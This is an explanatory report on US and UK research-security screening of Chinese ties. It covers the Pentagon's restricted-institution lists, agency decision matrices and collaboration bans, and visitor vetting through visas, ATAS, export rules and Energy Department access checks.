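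There is a case for listing the whole university. Colleagues share students and equipment, and a scientist from a listed laboratory can put only the university's name on a paper or an application. If the Pentagon listed just the laboratory, the university could also move a project to another department.

Listing a whole university causes many false alarms. If a university is listed over missile components, the listing also covers its cardiologists, whose American partners then have to explain or end the collaboration. Where the evidence concerns one laboratory, it seems better to list only that laboratory and ask further questions about the rest of the university. The Pentagon evidently thinks this can work at Huazhong. Whole-university listings make more sense for the Seven Sons, where so much of the research is for defence.

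The academy's entry is also ambiguous. It reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and names ten affiliates, although the academy has more than a hundred institutes. The University of Illinois described the academy itself as newly listed, but Moolenaar's request to add 14 more institutes would be largely redundant if the entry already covered all of them. An American who wants to host a botanist from an institute the entry doesn't name can't tell from the list whether that institute is covered.

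### Names that slip through

Screeners can also miss a listed institution because its name has changed or the list records it incorrectly. The Section 1286 list still includes the Strategic Support Force Information Engineering University, though China abolished the Strategic Support Force in 2024. It misspells two universities as "Xi'an Jiatong" and "Hangzhao Dianzi", so an exact search for either correct name finds nothing. For the Air Force Command College, the Chinese name column contains 院校代码 ("institution code"), apparently a column heading copied by mistake.

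The list also wrongly gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as a second name for Xi'an Technological University, which is a different university. A funder that relies on the English names could mistakenly flag a researcher with an honorary post at Xi'an University of Technology, which is not itself listed.

Searching a list by name can also miss subsidiaries. Of the 65 organisations that the Pentagon added to its Section 1260H list in June 2026, 48 were subsidiaries of companies already on it, according to WilmerHale. A search of the previous list for any of those 48 names would have found nothing. Lists of universities have a similar gap, because a university can work through a company or joint institute that has a different name. The Commerce Department put Fudan Microelectronics on the Entity List in September 2025, ten months before the Pentagon listed Fudan University.

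### The institute that MI5 named

Some organisations hide the ties that would get them listed as a risk. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued a public alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, also known as the China Academy of General Technology. MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to fund academic research that improves the spying technology of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. More than 100 academics linked to British institutions had contributed to the institute's projects without knowing its purpose, according to Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026). The work covered artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding data inside images or other files).

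The institute was not on the Section 1286 list that the Pentagon had published ten weeks earlier. The usual tests would probably not have exposed it either. It belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, but so do a great many Chinese organisations, and checks for defence laboratories or army supervision are meant to find ties to the military, not to an intelligence service. MI5 accepted that many academics and universities had dealt with the institute in good faith because of its "obfuscated links", according to China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026).

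The public has to take MI5's word for much of this, since the alert gave its conclusions but not the intelligence behind them. China replied with a flat denial, from which *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) takes its title. MI5's alert is more credible than that denial, because a false alert about a named institute would embarrass MI5 with the universities whose cooperation it needs. But a British academic who worked with the institute cannot examine the evidence.

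The alert also changed the academics' legal position. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told them to "end all arrangements" with the institute, as ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reported. Under the National Security Act 2023, people commit an offence if they materially assist a foreign intelligence service when they ought reasonably to know they are doing so. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) explains that anyone the institute supports can now be expected to know about its links. Before the alert, the security services had usually handled such concerns by speaking privately to university leaders.

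Searching for the institute's two names will not reveal all of its funding. MI5 also told academics to make sure that the institute is not the ultimate funder of projects with Chinese universities. Wonkhe points out that this is very hard to trace and that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations. A British computer scientist's contract may name only a respectable Chinese university, which may not volunteer who is paying.

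## How do American funding agencies decide on a proposal?

American funding agencies usually review foreign ties only after scientific reviewers have judged a proposal and the agency wants to fund it. The agency can then fund the project unchanged, refuse it, or require mitigation, meaning conditions such as ending an appointment or reporting more often. Agencies can reach different decisions about the same researcher. The Pentagon looks mainly at whom the researcher has worked with, while NIH looks at what the researcher failed to disclose. NSF looks at current posts, omissions from disclosures, and possible military uses of the research.

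### The Pentagon's matrix

The Pentagon issued its first decision matrix in June 2023 and has revised it every year. The version of 9 March 2026 changed more than any earlier revision, according to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. Officials assess each covered individual on four factors and place the findings in one of three rows: prohibited, mitigation required or no mitigation needed. Older versions had five rows, including two that let officials recommend or suggest mitigation without requiring it.

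The table below puts the rules of the Department of War matrix in plainer words.

| Factor | Prohibited | Mitigation required, if within the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | Taking part in a malign programme now | Taking part in one; or publishing with a co-author who is in one |
| Funding | Nothing under this factor | Receiving money from a foreign country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
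| Patents | Nothing under this factor | Filing a patent on US-funded research in a country of concern, or for an entity connected to one, before filing in the United States; filing first in any other country without disclosing it in the proposal; filing a patent with someone affiliated with a listed entity |
| Listed entities | Planning research with a listed entity or its employees; or funding either | Holding a post at a listed entity; or publishing with a co-author affiliated with one |

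A proposal needs no mitigation if officials find none of this. The patent rules do not settle how to treat a patent that a researcher files first in Germany and discloses in the proposal. The filing does not require mitigation, but it also falls outside the "no mitigation needed" row, which covers only patents filed first in the United States.

The funding rule is very broad because a "foreign entity of concern" includes any organisation subject to the jurisdiction of the Chinese government. Read literally, that covers a private foundation in Shanghai. The problem with the talent-programme rule is that an American can hardly know whether a co-author in China belongs to a malign programme, particularly if the co-author's contract requires secrecy.

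Officials work from "indicators", which can be as slight as a staff page or a social media post, so an out-of-date web page could start a review. The disclosure forms won't always settle the matter, because they cover most outside posts for only three years, while the matrix covers five. For the other two years, officials may have to rely on CVs, publications and web pages.

### Thirteen lists and a ban on equipment

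Until March 2026 the Pentagon's matrix used four lists of restricted organisations. It now uses 13:

- the Pentagon's own Section 1286 and Section 1260H lists;
- the Commerce Department's Entity List, Military End-User List and Denied Persons List;
- the Treasury's main sanctions list and its list of companies in China's military-industrial complex;
- the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade;
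- the Federal Communications Commission's list of telecommunications equipment and services that it considers a security risk;
- the Homeland Security Department's list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act;
- Chinese telecommunications companies named under section 889 of the 2019 defence act;
- Chinese semiconductor companies named under section 5949 of the 2023 defence act;
- the annex to Executive Order 14032, which bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies.

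Some of these lists have little to do with research. A company can be on the Homeland Security list because of forced labour in Xinjiang, which is a good reason not to buy from it but doesn't show whether it steals data.

The Pentagon also won't fund a university project that uses equipment from a listed organisation. Its officials told universities that the ban applies to the individual project and only to future awards. For example, a researcher on a new Pentagon project couldn't survey a test site with a drone from DJI, which is on the Section 1260H list. Colleagues in the same department could still use DJI drones on projects with other funders.

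### What a joint paper costs

The Pentagon prohibits collaboration with a listed entity only if it is part of the proposal. If a covered individual has published in the past five years with someone affiliated with a listed entity, the Pentagon requires mitigation, but it tells officials that co-authorship "should not be a basis for rejection".

This is a reasonable compromise, since a joint paper shows that two people worked together but not what either gained from it. It's less obvious what mitigation can achieve, because the conditions can't undo a paper published in 2022 and can only govern what the researcher does next. Pentagon programme offices set these conditions case by case, and Northwestern University gives reporting international travel as an example.

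Officials use the lists as they stand on the day of the review. The Pentagon added Fudan University to the Section 1286 list in July 2026, so a paper that an American wrote with Fudan colleagues in 2022 can now trigger mitigation, even though the American had no way to foresee the listing.

When a former student or visitor has changed jobs, Northwestern advises its researchers to print the address where that person did the work, not that of the new employer, because a listed entity's address could count against the Northwestern researcher's next proposal. This may not help, because the matrix can be read as covering anyone who works for a listed entity at the time of the review, whatever address the paper gives.

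### NSF's decision tree

In June 2024, NSF adopted a different process, which *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes as a way of "getting to yes" through the least disruptive conditions available. Rebecca Keiser, NSF's research-security chief, explained that if NSF turned down good proposals as too risky, the researchers might look for money elsewhere (Zhang, *Getting to ‘Yes’*, 2024).

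TRUST is a decision tree with three branches. NSF's research-security analysts first check whether senior people on the project currently hold a post with, or receive research support from, an organisation on the Entity List, the Section 1260H or 1286 list, or the annex to Executive Order 14032. They also check for malign talent programmes. Then they look for posts, activities and funding that the researchers should have disclosed and didn't.

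In the remaining branch, a team of five or six people, including programme staff, subject experts and security staff, reads the analysts' findings and considers whether the research itself could have foreseeable national-security uses. Some cases are easy, such as a quantum computer that could break standard encryption. Keiser admitted that the uses of early-stage research, which is most of what NSF pays for, are often much less tangible.

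If the team confirms a concern, NSF negotiates with the university. NSF may just explain its concerns to the researchers, or ask them to give up money from a troubling source. It may also ask for more frequent reports so it can tell if the work becomes sensitive. Keiser said that this would not necessarily end the project, and that NSF might consult defence officials about taking it over.

NSF planned to pilot this process in the 2025 fiscal year on quantum information science proposals that had already passed scientific review. It wanted to learn how much time and staff the process took, whether it was fair, and how much it delayed awards. Later stages would cover the other key technologies named in the CHIPS and Science Act. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* describes TRUST as the framework NSF uses, but NSF still publicly justifies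 it by its design, not by results from the pilot.

Kelvin Droegemeier, Trump's former science adviser, warned that applicants would learn to write proposals that avoid the trigger, so the worrying parts would appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. Keiser replied that programme officers had started contacting the security office about possible problems, most of which turned out to be harmless or easy to fix. This is encouraging about the officers, but it does not address whether applicants will learn to avoid the trigger.

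### Why NSF refused to list sensitive fields

In NSF's budget for fiscal year 2023, Congress asked the agency for a list of research areas with possible national-security implications. NSF commissioned another JASON report, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, and then told Congress that such a list could do more harm than good.

JASON had already doubted in 2019 that anyone could isolate a sensitive field. According to Keiser, JASON warned in its new report that a list of such fields would lead to one rule for all the research in a field, which would be too strict for some researchers and would miss less obvious risks. An AI group studying bird migration would face the same restrictions as one studying missile guidance, while a chemist who found an unexpected route to a new explosive might face none.

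A list still has advantages. Researchers can check it before they apply, whereas a review team gives its opinion only after they have planned the project and hired for it. A list also takes less work to use than case-by-case review. Keiser said her office was "very nervous" about extending case-by-case review to all of NSF, which receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds over 11,000.

### NIH and the Energy Department

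NIH also has a matrix, but apart from the legal bar on malign talent programmes, it treats a foreign post or grant as a problem mainly when the researcher has not disclosed it. This approach suits the harms that have worried NIH most, such as peer reviewers leaking applications and researchers having a second employer abroad. It does much less to address disclosed collaborations that might help a military.

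The Energy Department runs a due-diligence review before it makes an award. The review can cover companies and their owners as well as professors, because the department also funds industrial projects such as demonstration plants. Like the other agencies, the department can ask for mitigation, or decline to fund the project if it thinks mitigation won't work. According to Zhang, the department was still developing its own risk matrices in November 2024.

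### One investigator, three answers

Keller, an invented physicist at an American university, builds diamond sensors that detect very weak magnetic fields. The sensors could help doctors study the brain or help a submarine navigate without satellites, so Keller can plausibly apply to all three agencies. From 2021 until June 2023, Keller held an unpaid visiting post at a Chinese university on the Entity List. Keller told every funder about the post at the time, still lists it on a public CV, and still writes papers with two colleagues at that university. The agencies review the new proposals in January 2027.

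The Pentagon must require mitigation both because Keller's visiting post ended less than five years ago and because the co-authors work for a listed university. Keller disclosed the post, but that doesn't change the requirement, because disclosed posts also count as indicators. The post will stop counting in June 2028, but each new joint paper counts for another five years. The Pentagon might fund the project if Keller agrees to report trips to China. It will refuse if the proposal gives the co-authors a part in the project.

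Under TRUST, NSF would probably find nothing wrong with Keller's ties, because the post is no longer active and Keller didn't hide it. Joint papers are not among the criteria, although the review team might ask about them. But the sensors belong to quantum science, so the team would consider their use in navigation. NSF might ask for extra reports because of what the sensors can do, even if Keller had never been to China.

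NIH would have no reason to require mitigation for the post, since Keller disclosed it. The continuing papers need more care because NIH requires advance approval if colleagues abroad carry out a significant part of a project, and it treats joint authorship as one sign that this has happened. Keller can keep publishing with the two colleagues but should credit the NIH grant only on papers it paid for.

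If Keller had hidden the post, the order of severity might change. NIH would treat the omission as the main problem, and the case would also fall under TRUST's nondisclosure branch. At the Pentagon the post would stay in the same row, though officials say a pattern of omissions raises further concerns.

Each agency's answer makes sense given the harm it cares about most. The Pentagon has the best reason to worry about know-how reaching a foreign military, and NIH has long worried about researchers who mislead it. The differences are still a nuisance for Keller. Keiser told the National Academies committee that putting three different mitigation plans on the same investigator was "just not okay", but she also feared that a common approach would settle at the "lowest common denominator".

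### From mitigation to flat bans

The agencies' approaches have since become more similar, mostly through bans. Section 215 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that a university conducts with an institution on the Section 1286 list or with that institution's employees. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for an individual grant if doing so serves national security.

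The Pentagon then went further than Congress required. A memorandum of 7 January 2026 led to the ban on collaborating with organisations on any of the 13 lists and on using their equipment. In the matrix, the waiver appears only in connection with Section 215. The memorandum also introduced a shared store of risk reviews, annual spot checks of awards and work on automated vetting, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

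NSF followed on 8 July, announcing in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that it would stop funding any collaboration with organisations on US restricted lists or with their employees. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 such lists. Senior people on a project could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research support from one during the award. They and their university would certify this when they applied.

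The ban was a sharp change for an agency that had promised to look for ways to approve projects. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. NSF said mitigation was "not sufficient" because the government had already found that these organisations' behaviour warranted restrictions. It did not base the decision on anything it had learned from the quantum pilot. It had also told Congress that a list of fields would be too blunt, and a list of institutions has much the same defect when it covers whole universities.

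The ban would change little for Keller at first. Keller no longer holds the post, so he or she could sign the certification, but could not bring the two colleagues into NSF-funded work. Keller could apparently still write papers with them using other funding.

The ban is not yet in force. NSF plans to introduce it with a new set of grant rules in the 2027 fiscal year, and some universities expected both on 1 October. But the rules were still a draft in late November, when FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 scientific societies, sent NSF comments on a revised version, which keeps the ban. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that NSF still faced calls to change its research-security policies.

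NSF did give way on other matters. Its first draft followed a White House budget office plan to rewrite the terms of federal grants, but *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported in November that NSF had dropped this. The plan would ban all collaboration with countries of concern, whether or not the institution involved is listed. Congress has blocked the plan, but only until 11 December 2026 (AIBS, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*).

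The two bans would apply differently to work with the chemist Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize and has since moved from Berkeley to Tsinghua University. Under NSF's ban, an NSF-funded chemist could probably still work with Yaghi, because the Pentagon lists only a security and strategy centre at Tsinghua. The budget office's plan would make the collaboration illegal, according to 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese news article that summarises a report in *Science*.

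### The bills in Congress

Some legislators want a ban that agencies cannot relax. The SAFE Research Act, sponsored by John Moolenaar of the House China committee, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked with institutions tied to foreign adversaries in the previous five years, even if that work was legal at the time. The House included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final act. The final act kept Section 215, which restricts only what a university does with Pentagon money.

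H.R. 8901 in the House and S. 4525 in the Senate take that more limited approach but extend it to the whole government. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, the title of both bills, would bar anyone from using a federal research award to collaborate with an organisation on a US restricted list. The House text also covers individuals "associated" with such an organisation, which could include more people than the "employees" in NSF's notice, such as an honorary professor who may not work for the university. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes one of them first.

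### The argument over the bans

Moolenaar called NSF's ban commendable and common sense, and urged other agencies to copy it. The House China committee argues that taxpayers should not pay for research with organisations that their own government considers a security risk. There is also a good practical argument for a ban, because mitigation depends on promises about what happens in a laboratory in China that American officials cannot inspect. A ban is at least easy to understand, and it spares NSF from assembling a review team for every doubtful tie.

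Critics reply that the government drew up most of these lists for other purposes. Hu Dingkun notes in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, that the Entity List does not forbid joint papers and that the Section 1260H list was meant only to keep companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain. This is a weak legal objection, since NSF can attach its own conditions to its money. But it is a good objection to NSF's reasoning, because a decision that a company shouldn't supply the Pentagon does not show that joint research with it is dangerous. The objection is weaker against the Section 1286 list, which Congress created to protect research.

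American universities worry more about what the ban covers. COGR, the association of research universities, has asked whether "collaboration" includes joint authorship, since it says the two are not always the same. But FASEB welcomed the revised draft for tying the ban to specific, named lists and protecting international conferences and open exchange. In *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*, the University of Rochester warns researchers that the ban will affect work with their own former students and colleagues. For example, a doctoral student who graduates from Rochester and takes a job at a listed university could no longer work with their former supervisor on an NSF project.

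Universities also face a legal risk, since they would have to find and stop prohibited activity before spending NSF's money. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* notes that NSF's notice leaves unclear whether the ban will reach existing grants and whether universities will have to certify only once. That gives universities another reason to avoid Chinese partners, even unlisted ones.

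Scientists object to losing the collaborations. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who had organised hundreds of colleagues against an earlier attempt by Moolenaar to restrict work with China, said the policy would do American science nothing but harm. That is too strong, because some listed institutions build weapons and American laboratories are better off not working with them. *Science* also exaggerated a little when it wrote that the ban covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions", a passage quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. The lists name hundreds, and Tsinghua as a whole is not among them, but they include many of the institutions that American scientists most want to work with.

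The bans also make each listing more consequential, because the new rules end collaborations that under TRUST would have prompted a discussion with the university. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute predicted in July that NSF's policy would let Moolenaar get anyone he liked onto a prohibited list. Three months later Moolenaar sent the Pentagon the request for 134 additions to the Section 1286 list. If the Pentagon agrees, it will have to stop funding university research with all of them, unless an assistant secretary grants a waiver.

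## How are visiting scientists checked before they are given access?

American funders screen the senior people on a grant, and a visiting scientist usually isn't one of them. So a visiting postdoc could hold a post at a listed organisation without ever filling in a form about it.

Publication searches tend to miss visitors too. A chemist who spends a year in Ohio will normally sign that year's papers with the Ohio university's address, so anyone who looks up the author later sees a researcher at an American university. Digital Science warned in October 2026 that this can hide earlier ties. Nearly half of the people it found with both a US and a restricted affiliation had held the US one for two years or less.

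Hosts and governments therefore run separate checks on visitors at several points between invitation and departure. The invented case of Lin, a battery chemist, illustrates how well these checks work against someone who lies. Lin works at a civilian Chinese university that is on no American list, but she previously spent three years at a laboratory of the National University of Defence Technology. She leaves that job off her CV and extends the dates of two other jobs to cover the gap. She wants to spend a year at an American university and then run experiments at a US national laboratory.

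### The invitation, and who pays

A visit usually begins with an email to a professor, who reads the visitor's CV and a few papers to decide whether the visitor would be useful. The professor mainly judges the visitor's skill as a chemist, and may be glad of a capable colleague whose salary somebody else pays. If the university checks Lin's current employer against the lists, it will find nothing. Phoning her former supervisors or having someone search Chinese journals for her name in Chinese characters would work better. The search could find papers from the military laboratory, if the laboratory let her publish any.

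The host also learns who is paying. The China Scholarship Council, which China's education ministry controls, funds many Chinese visitors, and its contracts worry many universities. Students pledge allegiance to the state and must keep in touch with the Chinese embassy, according to Peng in the South China Morning Post. *Tens of thousands of students pledge loyalty to Beijing before arriving abroad*, from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, found that the council's rules call for strict checks on applicants' political ideology. Each applicant also needs two guarantors, often their parents, who can pay if the applicant breaks the contract, The PIE News notes. Some contracts in Sweden had a clause that a family member should stay in China until the student returned, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities 'in tricky position' on Chinese student contracts* (2023).

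In August 2020, after briefings from law enforcement, the University of North Texas emailed 15 visiting scholars to say that it was ending its relationship with them and that their exchange visas had been terminated. They had a month to leave the country, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The University of Copenhagen paused new enrolments while it reviewed the contracts, but wanted current students to finish their degrees, its newspaper Uniavisen reported. Friedrich Alexander University in Erlangen, Germany, stopped taking the council's scholars in June 2023, citing industrial espionage. This applies only to future applicants with no other funding, according to The European Conservative's *German University Excludes Chinese Students for Fear of Spying*. In 2025 the House China committee urged seven American institutions to leave the scheme, and some replied that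 they were already doing so, according to WORLD's *Experts warn China uses students to steal U.S. research*. In England, some university leaders complained to Times Higher Education that the regulator was pressing them to cut such links without clear guidance.

A state scholarship is weak evidence of spying, because governments fund students in many subjects and often require them to return home afterwards. The United States, for example, requires foreign Fulbright scholars to spend two years in their own country before they can settle in America. The guarantors are a better reason for concern. If an official asked a student for a colleague's unpublished data, the student might fear that refusing would leave their parents, as guarantors, with a large bill.

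But turning these students away penalises the people under pressure. Scholars quoted by Times Higher Education in 2023 wanted universities to take Beijing's influence seriously without depriving students of a chance to study abroad. A university could instead fund students in sensitive fields itself, so that they never need the contract. Dartmouth College already pays half the tuition of its doctoral students on the scheme and gives them a stipend, according to WPLN, but these students are still bound by the contract.

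None of this affects Lin, because her own university is paying for her year abroad. A ban on the council's scholars would not stop Lin, but it would exclude an honest student of medieval history.

### The American visa

Lin next applies for a J-1 visa, which the United States gives to exchange visitors. In May 2020 Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers tied to institutions that support military-civil fusion. The bar covers former jobs and studies as well as current ones, so Lin's past could keep her out. It has no expiry date, and Joe Biden left it in place.

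The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). Consular officers refused another 1,964 in 2021, according to Forbes figures cited by The PIE News. Neither number is a count of people who had done military research, because officers could refuse a visa over the applicant's institution alone. One doctoral student went home to see family, could not get a visa to return, and had to continue the course remotely. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, told The PIE News that it understood only a small number of graduate students were affected but wanted more transparency about the decisions.

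The proclamation therefore works best against applicants who tell the truth. An officer who knew about Lin's three years at the military university would almost certainly refuse her, but has no reason to if they see only her false CV and no intelligence agency has a record of her. Lying is still risky because the State Department can revoke her visa later and the deception can bar her from the country for life.

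In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to go much further. WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will 'aggressively' revoke visas for many Chinese students* reports that the revocations would include students with connections to the Chinese Communist Party and those in "critical fields", and that all future Chinese applicants would face closer scrutiny. GPB quoted a State Department spokesperson as saying the government would not tolerate the party's "exploitation of U.S. universities". Dawn reported that Beijing called the plan discriminatory. Party connections are a poor guide to risk because the party has about 100 million members, including many Chinese academics.

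Applicants who are refused a visa can do little about it. Congress has authorized the State Department to issue, refuse and revoke visas, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the government's power over immigration is strongest when it decides whom to admit (Congressional Research Service, *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*, 2026).

The government has also tried to limit how long visitors can stay without another check. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) describes a July 2026 rule that would cap student visas at four years. A federal judge paused the rule for student and exchange visas on 14 September, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*. The rule would let officials check a student again during a long doctorate, but it would not add a check to a one-year visit like Lin's.

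### Britain's technology check

If Lin had chosen a British university, she would probably have needed clearance from the Foreign Office before she could get a visa. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is meant to stop people from acquiring knowledge that could help build weapons of mass destruction, the missiles that carry them, or advanced conventional weapons. Visiting researchers need a certificate for work at doctoral level or above in sensitive parts of science, engineering, medicine and technology, according to the University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. Many students in those subjects need one too. Some nationalities are exempt, including Americans and EU citizens, but the requirement applies to everyone else whatever their visa type, according to the University of Southampton's guidance for students, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

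The minister Seema Malhotra told MPs in January 2026 that applications to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme had doubled from about 17,000 in 2017 to 35,000 in 2025, and that officials decide about 98% within 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) gives the counts behind the 98% figure: of 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, 670 ran late. These counts slightly overstate the share decided on time, because applications from the final six weeks had not yet had time to be late.

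Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for St Andrews, gave less favourable figures. She said that some applicants there had waited up to six months, and that delays had affected the start dates of a tenth of the university's ATAS students. Both sets of figures can be right, because a student who applies in August may get an answer within the target and still miss the start of term, particularly as the checks come one after another. According to a correction in Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026), the university will not confirm a place until the student has ATAS clearance, and the student cannot apply for a visa without that confirmation.

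A Syrian academic at St Andrews was renewing a visa when his father died. Officials told him he would have to restart both applications if he left Britain, and he missed the funeral. When Chamberlain's staff rang the Foreign Office, it told them it did not know what ATAS was. Malhotra replied that officials completed the check within about 14 days once the case reached the right team, and that the department was working to sort applications faster and add staff for complex ones.

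It is much harder to tell how many dangerous applicants ATAS stops. In another answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government refused to release approvals and refusals by country, citing national security. Officials can send difficult cases outside the Foreign Office for further security checks, so they might find Lin's military post in an intelligence file. But if her application describes only a civilian career in an ordinary branch of chemistry, they may not consider her case difficult.

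### Export control inside the laboratory

After Lin arrives in the United States, the university hosting her still has to consider what it may show her. The "deemed export" rules on sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals apply even if nothing leaves the building, so letting her watch a process or training her to run a machine can count as an export. According to Mayer Brown, whether the university needs a licence depends on the technology, what she will use it for, her nationality and her institution.

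Most of Lin's work would need no licence, because open research is exempt. But the exemption covers what the research produces, not controlled know-how that outsiders share with the laboratory. If a battery company gives the group an unpublished manufacturing process and insists on secrecy, the university must check whether the process is controlled and, if so, whether sharing it with Lin requires a licence.

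The export-control check is fairly hard to cheat by lying, because nationality can trigger the licence requirement and a passport is harder to falsify than a CV. But if the project involves no controlled technology, export law gives the university no reason to look into Lin's career. The university could be in more trouble if she were hiding a current employer on the Entity List, because sharing technology with her might then count as sending it to that employer.

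### Entry to a national laboratory

The US Energy Department vets visitors to its 17 national laboratories more thoroughly than an ordinary university could. Its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) sets out the current rules, which date from 31 March 2026 and cover remote access to information as well as entry to buildings. Lin's host must explain what she will see, where she will work, why she needs to be there and which of the department's programmes will benefit.

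The department counts China as a "country of risk", so Lin must also complete a long questionnaire. She has to provide:

- ten years of work history without gaps, or her history since she turned 18 if that is shorter;
- all her education, and contact details for her doctoral adviser if she finished within the past ten years;
- every publication and its co-authors, every patent, and the journals she has reviewed for in the past ten years;
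- whoever is funding her stay, and any money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years;
- any service, however long ago, in such a country's military, intelligence or security services;
- any close relatives who work for its government.

These rules can apply to people who aren't Chinese citizens. A Canadian born in Shanghai counts as a national of a country of risk, and so does a German who works for a Chinese university. Americans with a second nationality are exempt.

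The department's counterintelligence office then arranges "indices checks", in which other government agencies search their records for information on the visitor. For Lin, these checks normally have to finish before she starts, and the department recommends applying at least 45 days ahead. In exceptional circumstances, a consultation with counterintelligence staff can replace the checks. Her access can last up to two years before she needs a new approval.

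Lin is most likely to get caught at this stage. Her false dates must agree with her papers, her patents and what her adviser remembers, and a single article with the military laboratory's address could expose them. The question about military service has limited use, because a civilian chemist at a military university might honestly answer no. If the laboratory learns of the missing post after she arrives, it has 30 days to decide whether to suspend, revoke or continue her access. A deliberate omission is grounds for revoking it.

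Lin's host also has to supervise her. The host must understand the work well enough to know what she is doing, must not have too many visitors to keep track of, and must report suspicious activity. Someone from a country of risk may not host a visitor from such a country, so another Chinese national at the laboratory could not host Lin.

Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter the non-public parts of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore or Sandia, the three American nuclear-weapons laboratories. The ban also covers weapons plants and sites that directly support naval nuclear propulsion. The energy secretary, or the head of the agency that runs the weapons sites, can waive it for an individual but must certify to Congress that the visit serves national security. Congress created the ban in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. Marco Rubio, then a senator, had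 wanted it to cover all 17 of the energy department's national laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### Red, yellow and green research

The Department of Energy considers the project as well as the person. Its *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026) sorts unclassified topics into three colours across six fields: quantum information science, high-performance computing, artificial intelligence, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators. The colours apply only to dealings with China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea. They are meant to protect valuable work that classification and export law do not control.

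Most early research is green and needs no extra protection. Yellow topics are on a watch list, and each laboratory decides how to handle them. A topic becomes red when it is mature enough that sharing it without proper vetting could significantly harm American interests.

In quantum computing, experiments with devices of up to 2,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) are green. Designs for systems with up to 20,000 can be yellow. Larger ones are presumably red, but the published tables list only green and yellow topics. Artificial intelligence work generally gets the same colour as the subject it is used for, so a model that replaces yellow battery experiments is also yellow.

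Lin could still work on a red topic, but her host would need many approvals. The department's local office must first agree to pursue the request. The laboratory then has to show how her access would benefit the United States, and counterintelligence officers run a deeper background check with other intelligence agencies. An under secretary makes the final decision.

A project's colour can also change while Lin is working on it. In battery research, basic work on how materials behave is green, and a new material turns yellow when it performs about as well as the best existing technology in a tiny test cell. The department gives inconsistent thresholds for red. In one passage, mature work turns red once it beats the state of the art on at least one measure and is comparable on the others, while in another it turns red as it approaches the state of the art but before it gets there. Laboratory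 experts make the final decision, and they may have to move Lin off her green project if it goes very well.

The department makes a large exception for user facilities, such as powerful X-ray sources, which it opens to outside scientists. People who come to do research under a user agreement skip the matrix review, unless the facility is at a weapons laboratory. Lin would still have to complete the questionnaire and undergo the indices checks, but nobody would have to determine her experiment's colour rating in the matrix.

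### What auditors found

The department has applied some of its rules less carefully than it wrote them. Since 2020 a separate order, 486.1A, has banned its employees and laboratory staff from foreign government talent programmes and restricted other work sponsored by the governments of countries of risk. The order applies to people on the payroll, including Chinese nationals, and to hosts like Lin's.

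Inspectors reviewed all 89 disclosures from the 2021 and 2022 fiscal years and found that 49 lacked required information, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025). Laboratories failed to submit nine quarterly reports, and the advisory body responsible for reading the quarterly reports had never read any. One laboratory employee had falsely denied having state-linked affiliations for three years. Order 486.1A did not require staff to sign an annual statement or set a penalty for violations.

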